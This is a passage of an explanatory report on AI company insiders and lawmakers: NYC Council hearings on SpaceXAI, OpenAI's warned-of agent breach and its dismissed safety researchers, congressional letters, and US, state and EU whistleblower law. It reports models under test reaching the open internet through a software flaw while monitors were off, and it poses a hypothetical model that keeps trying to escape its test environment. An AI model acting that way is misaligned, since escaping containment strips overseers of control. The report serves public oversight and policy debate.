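SpaceXAI agreed to appear two days after the council announced it would go to court, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. The timing suggests the company took the threat of a judge's order more seriously than the subpoena. On 16 October Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles the company's government relations, testified by video to the council's Committee on Technology.

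The committee also heard Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, the Musk company that SpaceX bought in February 2026. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its first employees and was dismissed in September 2025. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he says that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, fired him for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that, by Kim's account, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba disregarded Musk's wishes. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of AI. His lawsuit and his new job both give him a reason to want the council to believe him.

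BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that he told the committee only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. The company could check the figure against its staff records, but the result would depend on who counts as working on safety. The three might not include an engineer who spent part of the week on Grok's safeguards, for example.

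Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations, although Kim had sued four months earlier and the press had covered the lawsuit. She may have been telling the truth, since her job does not involve managing engineers. But SpaceXAI could have briefed her or sent someone who knew the case. Because it did neither, the committee heard only Kim's side. Dwyer's answer had left the council with a similar problem.

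Menin tested Grok herself at the hearing and showed that it could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid said the company's safety team could investigate the incident but did not directly address the images. Like the Instagram test by Blumenthal's staff in 2021, her test showed that a safeguard could fail but not how often. Anyone with access to Grok could try to repeat it, which was not true of most of what the council had heard about frontier models.

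Menin called the company's testimony not credible, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*. Her demonstration undermined the company's claim to focus on safety, but it did not show why xAI had fired Kim. A California court may decide that question.

### The bills

The council was considering ten bills on AI. These were among the main proposals:

| Proposal | What it would do |
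|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Pay people who report violations a share of the fines or penalties recovered from AI companies |
| Right to sue | Let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in certain circumstances |
| Outside validation | Require a third party to validate some systems before companies deploy them in the city, with a proposed fine of $25,000 for each system deployed without it |
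| Kill switch | Make sure that a person can shut down an AI model; Dugan describes a switch run by the city |
| Consumer information | Tell consumers more about the safety of AI models |
| Deepfakes | Ban unauthorised AI-generated depictions of elected officials |
| Chatbot privacy | Protect the data that people share with chatbots |

The reward bill, which Menin sponsored, is the most relevant to insiders. It could encourage employees to come forward when doing so might end their careers. But it pays a share of fines, so somebody must first show that a company broke a law. Coxon claims that people no longer check AI-written code carefully. That might be a serious danger without being illegal, in which case he would receive nothing.

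Small fines would also mean small rewards for whistleblowers. A hypothetical 30 percent share of a $25,000 fine would be $7,500. That is unlikely to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a job, unless the company had deployed many systems without validation.

Another problem is that the council cannot regulate AI nationally. It can investigate matters that affect New York and act within its own powers, as Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta* points out. The validation bill applies to systems that companies deploy in the city, but much of what worried Coxon and Kokotajlo happens earlier, while companies train models and use them internally, often outside New York. Coxon said that kill switches might help in the short term but that development of frontier models needed to slow down, which a city can hardly bring about alone.

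The representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supported safeguards including third-party evaluations. Friend wanted a comprehensive federal framework and argued that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. This is true of many harms, but existing law helps less when it requires proof of intent, and Ohm had told senators that many hacking offences do. A right to sue could matter in such cases, depending on what the bill required victims to prove. When Menin asked the companies about liability for deaths and serious financial losses, she was frustrated that they gave so few direct answers.

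Some witnesses, including a lawyer for the privacy group EPIC (2026), urged the council to address harms that AI was already causing New Yorkers. The bills on deepfakes and chatbot privacy are better suited to addressing those harms than to preventing a loss of control, and a city is better placed to enforce them.

Menin hoped the package would become a model for the rest of the country. After SpaceXAI's testimony, Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the Committee on Technology, said the council would keep pursuing legislation. In press releases between late October and mid-November, the council announced votes on horse-drawn carriages and help for veterans, but none on the ten AI bills. The most closely related vote was on a separate bill of Menin's, which would stop companies from using personal data and algorithms to charge each customer a different price.

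## The OpenAI employees who warned managers and the researchers it dismissed in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Congress learned from the press that two OpenAI employees had warned executives before the breach of Hugging Face, and that the company had fired three safety researchers after it. House Democrats raised both matters in letters that OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. The New York City Council also relied on press reports when it questioned Morgan Dwyer about the dismissals, four days after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported them.

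### The emails before the breach

The *New York Times* published its story about the warnings on 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing on rogue agents. According to DT Next's syndicated version, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the two employees emailed top executives months before the breach. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

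The *Times* reporters had seen the messages, which is good evidence that someone gave a warning and that executives answered it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on unnamed employees. The story leaves out which executives replied, which models the emails concerned and exactly when the employees sent them.

Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Sam Altman was not closely involved. Hawley had invited Altman to testify, but a committee might have learned more from Brockman or Stuckey.

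OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri told the *Times* that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. In the remarks it quoted, he did not dispute the emails. The *Times* disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want the full messages and not only the paper's summary. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued over harm the agents had caused, though a court would need the emails themselves.

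The story also described how OpenAI had treated outsiders who found flaws. In July the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The episode supports the employees' broader complaint that the company was slow to welcome bad news about security. But the flaw Hacktron found would have exposed staff conversations, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI monitored its models.

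### What OpenAI's own report admitted

OpenAI had already acknowledged other missed warnings in its technical report of 26 August, which Metz and Stone describe in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were using a software flaw to reach the open internet. The tests also ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

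Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited three dates from the published reports. Agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. Casar wrote that OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time.

This partly supports Hawley's charge that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and carried on. Someone at OpenAI knew in May that models had reached the internet. It is less clear whether the people running the July test knew this, or whether anyone understood the two later alerts. Ignoring an alert is a more serious failure than not seeing it, and OpenAI's internal messages could show whether staff ignored these alerts or didn't see them.

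The employees' emails reportedly warned in advance that OpenAI was not watching closely enough, whereas an automated alert comes after a model has done something suspicious. Better monitoring might well have helped. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident. The replay was an easier test than a live one because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like.

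### From a leak investigation to three dismissals

The *Times* did not identify either employee as one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, and the two groups had different main concerns. The employees' emails were about whether OpenAI watched its models during tests. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worried that future models would reason in ways people could not read, making them hard to supervise even if OpenAI watched them all the time.

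The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times syndicated as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving the chain of thought. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist.

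By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the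 three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

The *Journal* broke the news on 1 October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers later described what OpenAI had told them, both in posts and in Wang's statement to the *Journal*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quote the posts.

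| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

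All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter of 8 October, they also denied being the source for The Information. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, accusing the three researchers of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not explain what the breach was. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

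A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, although Wang says OpenAI gave that access as the reason for dismissing her.

### What remains unproved

Nobody has shown publicly that the three researchers leaked confidential information from OpenAI. Their use of disappearing messages may have destroyed the best evidence for either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many people use them for ordinary reasons. Using them doesn't prove a leak, but it prevents the researchers from clearing themselves by producing the complete chats.

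Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Even if he is right, one of the researchers could have told him something that OpenAI considered secret. The two sides might also honestly disagree about what was secret, since Balesni says he removed the sensitive details from the proposal himself. OpenAI's worry about model designs was plausible. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff broad access to its systems, it too excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

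OpenAI's motive is just as uncertain. Korbak believes the company fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. All three had been unusually outspoken, which fits his explanation but also fits a leak investigation, because staff who talk a lot to outside groups are obvious people to question. OpenAI had evidently tolerated some public criticism from Korbak. Shortly before the dismissals, he had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

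The investigators also questioned other employees about the leak. The claim that OpenAI used the rule as a pretext would be considerably stronger if some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. It would be weaker if OpenAI had evidence against the three researchers that it lacked against everyone else. OpenAI could show that evidence to a committee in private without revealing its secrets to competitors. It could also give the researchers its reasons in writing, as Balesni has invited it to do.

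Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The leaked emails are an exception, but employees may be less willing to show such emails to a reporter after seeing OpenAI inspect their colleagues' personal phones.

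### The letters from House Democrats

On 10 August, seven weeks before the *Times* story, Casar and 28 other House Democrats had asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident and, if so, what it had done and why those measures had failed. This was the sixth of 23 questions in a letter that Representative Casar's office (2026) published. The members also asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. They asked the company to release its logs, and gave it until 24 August.

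OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar called the reply "insufficient" in a follow-up published on 2 September (Representative Casar's office, 2026). By his account, OpenAI had not released the logs and had largely pointed him to material that was already public, including its conference presentation and METR's report. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar wanted full answers by 15 September. He also judged Anthropic's reply to a similar letter inadequate, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Representative Casar's office, 2026).

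His follow-up listed nine unanswered points, including how often models had reached the internet without permission and whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the breach. It did not include the question about warnings. He introduced the list as examples, so he may have noticed that this question was also unanswered and left it out. He may also have overlooked it, which would have been easy if he did not know that anyone had given a warning.

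After the *Journal* reported the dismissals, Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. In his next letter, dated 29 October, he called the three "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats signed the letter and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

They now cited the two employees' warnings reported in the *Times* and pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned them. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

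The question about what the researchers had shared is probably the most useful, because a specific answer could be checked against messages and company policies. A promise about whistleblowers would settle less, since OpenAI already says it doesn't fire people for raising concerns and could make the promise while still maintaining that these three had broken a different rule.

### What a minority's letter can compel

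Democrats were in the minority in the House, so Casar could ask for answers but not enforce a deadline. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that minority members cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. On 10 August Casar had also led a letter asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the chief executives, because Johnson and the Republican committee chairs control the schedule.

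Seniority does not solve this problem for a member of the minority. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley was in the minority in 2024 when his staff twice asked OpenAI for records of its employment agreements. The company had not supplied them by early August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

A letter from the majority can look similar, but a company has more reason to cooperate with it because the sender may be able to compel an answer later. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May asking for information about conflicts of interest, and could issue a subpoena if the answer was unsatisfactory. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing on the breach, according to House Homeland Security Committee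 Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*.

The risk of prosecution is probably lower too. Casar sits on the Oversight Committee, but his letters came from a group of individual members, not a committee investigation, so even a false answer might fall outside the false-statement law. Leaving out the employees' warnings would be even harder to punish, unless OpenAI had a legal duty to disclose them.

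The August letter was still worth sending. It asked about warnings before the public knew of any, and OpenAI replied in writing, so lawmakers could later compare the reply with the *Times* story. Reporters had seen the emails, but Casar had no power to obtain them. Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee, was better placed to get them and had already asked OpenAI for its internal communications in September. If the company complied fully, the material it turned over should include the two employees' emails and the executives' answers.

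## What employees may lawfully tell a legislature

The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives could also have sent their emails straight to Hawley's subcommittee. They would first have wanted to know whether OpenAI could sue them or fire them. The answers can differ because, in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that no law forbids. An employee may therefore be free to speak to Congress and still lose their job for it.

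### Contracts and trade secrets

A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person from revealing confidential information, such as unpublished test results or the design of a model. A former employee bound by one can still tell senators that a company is reckless, as long as the testimony leaves out confidential details. A non-disparagement agreement, like the one Wynn-Williams signed, forbids such criticism, so a witness who has signed both can safely say little about the company that isn't favorable.

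Courts can refuse to enforce such contracts when they would keep evidence of wrongdoing from the authorities. But a witness may not know whether a court will do so until the company has taken legal action, and many people would rather stay quiet than pay lawyers to find out. Wynn-Williams testified while under an arbitrator's order that no court had reviewed.

Equity also gives a company leverage over its employees. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar interests, which employees earn, or "vest", over several years. If the company is private, staff often need its cooperation to sell their equity. A company that can cancel someone's equity, or exclude that person from the next sale, can put pressure on them without suing.

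Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets, but it gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A witness could lose that immunity by revealing a secret at a televised hearing, because the hearing is not confidential. A private meeting with committee staff solves that problem, but the immunity still does not cover an employee who is worried about a danger that breaks no law.

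### What a subpoena changes

Many confidentiality contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, such as testimony under subpoena, and a court would be very unlikely to punish a witness for giving answers that a committee had compelled. The contract may still require the witness to tell the company first, which gives the company time to object or to ask the committee to hear the evidence in private.

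A subpoena excuses a witness only for disclosing what the committee demands. It does not excuse repeating the same facts to a reporter, and it does not in itself stop an employer from firing the witness.

In 2024, Helen Toner, who had confidentiality obligations, did not tell senators what Sam Altman had got wrong in his reports to the board. A subpoena and a closed session might have got them the details.

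### OpenAI's exit contracts

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Departing staff who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited any mention of its existence. Before her report, an outsider could easily have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had few complaints.

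Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but the documents showed that the threat wasn't confined to one exit form. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

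Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and say there was little legal protection at the time. No court had ruled against the contracts, so other companies could try similar ones.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo and Saunders both signed it, and Saunders later attached it to his Senate testimony. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws were little help, because most protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

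They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

A company could ignore these requests, or accept them and change its mind later. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had written to a regulator with legal powers, the SEC, asking it to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for tips. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

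An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible securities violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over such wording, although the agency knew of no case in which KBR had used the wording to silence anyone. Altman's point that OpenAI had never enforced its equity clause would therefore not have answered a complaint under this rule. The rule protects only contact with the SEC, so employees who wanted to speak to Congress needed a different law.

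### Why employers want secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. If an engineer describes an unrepaired security hole at a public hearing, foreign spies can hear it too. A rival that learns how a company trained its newest model may save months of work, and the company cannot undo the disclosure. Even Saunders left the technical details out of his public testimony.

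Leaks can also make safety work harder inside a company. Managers who expect their staff to leak secrets will probably let fewer people see sensitive projects, and may exclude the safety team. Employees may also misjudge what a competitor could learn from a document that seems harmless.

The "Right to Warn" letter accepts that companies should be able to protect trade secrets and that people who report risks should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Its signatories and the AI companies are closer on secrecy than the dispute over OpenAI's contracts suggests. A committee can meet most of the security concern by taking sensitive evidence in private.

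The need to protect secrets cannot justify a non-disparagement agreement, since criticism based on public facts reveals none. An employer can reply that a departing employee who accepts a payout has sold the right to criticise. That bargain is reasonable if the money is extra, but much less so if the company is threatening to take back what the employee has already earned.

### Federal securities law

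Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. The act protects employees, mainly at listed companies, who report fraud against investors or breaches of SEC rules, and the people they may tell include members and committees of Congress. An engineer at Google or Meta could use it if they believed that executives were deceiving shareholders about a model's safety, but not if they thought the model was dangerous and the company had told investors the truth.

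The Dodd-Frank Act added rewards for tips to the SEC and stronger remedies against retaliation. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that those remedies protect only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who goes only to a Senate committee can't use them.

Another federal law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It would protect a scientist at a government testing institute, for example, but not a colleague who had moved to OpenAI.

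### State laws

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for warning about a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such warnings. These employees may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not mention Congress. A committee might count as a "federal authority", but a court might not agree.

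To meet the threshold, the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this much narrower than the standard for federal employees, which courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe.

SB 53 also covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who notices a problem while improving a model's coding skills may fall outside the law, although such engineers are often the first to see something odd.

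New York's general whistleblower law is better suited to legislative testimony. It protects current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. The public bodies they may report to include Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies such as the New York City Council. Employees must usually try to alert their employer first, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent. But much of the frontier AI workforce is in California, and engineers there cannot normally rely on New York employment law.

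Congress might also override some of the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it. By late November, Trahan was reworking the package's frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53's whistleblower section is part of a frontier safety law, so whether it survives depends on the final wording. New York's protection looks safer because it is part of ordinary employment law.

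### European rules

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect workers who report breaches of many EU laws. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to workers who report breaches of the Act, from August 2026 under its original timetable. Workers can report inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go public, with more protection than most American laws offer, if the authorities fail to act in time or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

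The EU whistleblower directive protects a report of danger only if the danger involves a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless training run might break European law even if it broke no American law. This does little for an engineer in San Francisco, because the protection comes from the employment laws of individual European countries. A colleague in Paris or Dublin would have a much stronger claim.

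### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley would close part of the gap in American law. He argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from speaking to the federal government, including Congress. His office calls the use of such agreements "alleged" in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but presents it as fact in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*. OpenAI's old contracts justify the stronger wording for at least one company.

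The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They need only a reasonable belief that what they report falls into one of three categories:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

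Saunders's account of OpenAI's weak access controls closely fits the first category. He would not have needed to show that anyone had stolen a model or that a theft would cause a disaster.

The third category, which matters most for dangers that break no law, covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill more broadly, as protecting people who disclose the danger itself. Under the text, an employee who spots a problem before anyone else has had time to act might not yet have a failure to report. The two OpenAI employees would have been in a stronger position once they had the executives' reply.

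The danger must also be specific. Courts that apply the same phrase to government employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A warning that a particular model keeps breaking out of its test environment could qualify. Coxon's forecast that humanity will probably lose control of AI might not, unless he tied it to something his employer was doing.

The bill would expressly protect information given to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", as well as testimony in a congressional investigation. It would also protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, supervisors, and colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. The list omits state legislatures and city councils, so the bill would not clearly have protected the former researchers who testified in New York.

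Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $800,000 in back pay. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity, which can be worth more than an AI researcher's salary.

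The burden of proof is easier for employees to meet because it follows the rules for airline whistleblowers. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

This could matter in a case like that of the senior safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns in the weeks before. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, if her warning counted as a protected disclosure and contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need strong evidence for its explanation.

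The airline rules that the bill borrows give employees 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) highlights the bill's six-year time limit, but in the bill's text that limit applies to the later lawsuit. An employee who waited a year to complain could therefore be too late.

Under the bill, no contract could waive an employee's protections or require the employee to go through arbitration before seeking the bill's remedies. Non-disclosure agreements would otherwise remain valid. Because the bill protects only "lawful" acts, a company could still argue that a witness who revealed a trade secret at a public hearing was not protected. The bill also offers no rewards, unlike the SEC's programme or the New York City Council's proposal.

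### A dangerous training run that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco notices that a model in training keeps trying to get out of its test environment and is getting better at it. Managers know but let the run continue because they want to release the model in the spring. If the company has followed its published safety plan and no law forbids the run, the engineer's protection depends largely on whom he or she tells.

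| Whom the engineer tells | Protection now | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | SB 53, if the engineer works on serious safety risks and the danger is catastrophic | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes the company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| A regulator | SB 53 on the same conditions, for the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same condition |
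| A congressional committee | Uncertain, because SB 53 does not name Congress | Yes, on the same condition |
| An outside safety group | None under SB 53 | None |
| A journalist | None under SB 53 | None |

The engineer should probably start by reporting the problem to the manager in writing. The manager may fix it. If the manager instead replies that the release date matters more, that would be good evidence of a failure to respond to the problem. The engineer could then approach committee staff in private, with a lawyer, and describe the model's behaviour without explaining how the company built it. A subpoena would help with the confidentiality contract.

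The last two rows leave out people who may understand the danger best. A group such as METR could probably judge the model's behaviour better than most congressional staff, yet the bill would not protect the engineer for asking METR's opinion. The OpenAI researchers dismissed in 2026 had been in contact with outside safety groups. Employers would object, with some justification, to a law that let staff share secrets with any nonprofit they trusted. A legislature could instead approve a few groups that agree to keep secrets, similar to the independent organisation that "Right to Warn" asked for.

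A journalist can create pressure that a committee's minority members cannot, as OpenAI's retreat over its exit contracts showed. But going to a journalist would carry the greatest legal risk for the engineer. Going to both a journalist and a committee could also weaken a later retaliation claim, because the company could say it fired the engineer for the leak and would have done so even if the engineer had never contacted the committee.

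### The attempt to pass the bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors, including Hawley and Blackburn, who have both chaired hearings with insider witnesses. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it. Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, who could schedule one as chairman of the committee that received the bill.

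In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A vote to begin debate on the bill in the Senate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it even if most others support the bill. On 16 September Rand Paul had blocked a bill this way. It was Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a kill switch in advanced AI models, and Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence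 risks* (2026).

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Kennedy's was presumably one of them. Grassley's attempt did not produce a law either, and Legal 500 listed his bill as pending on 5 November. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that separate talks on a wider AI safety bill had also stalled, and that Senator Ted Cruz ruled out committee action before the election.

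At the start of December the defence bill was still under negotiation, so the Grassley-Coons amendment remained a possible route. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were by then pushing to add chip export restrictions to the defence bill. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. If the whistleblower bill does not pass before then, it expires and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

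## Which claims by insiders were later confirmed

Legislators deciding how far to protect insiders will want to know how often insiders are right. The record is short, and the companies still hold most of the evidence that could settle the claims. The table covers eight of the more specific ones. "Confirmed" means that a company admitted the main point or that outsiders established it from records, and "untested" means that no public evidence settles the claim.

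| Claim | Basis | Company's response | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it (Toner) | Press reports, though she was an OpenAI director at the time | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it | Early complaints from users in India | Confirmed |
| OpenAI hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o (Toner) | Second-hand | The tests were "squeezed" but sufficient | Staff described seven to nine days of testing | Confirmed |
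| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models (Saunders) | Direct observation | OpenAI played down a separate breach in 2023 | That breach did not reach the models | Untested, though his wider complaint about security has some support |
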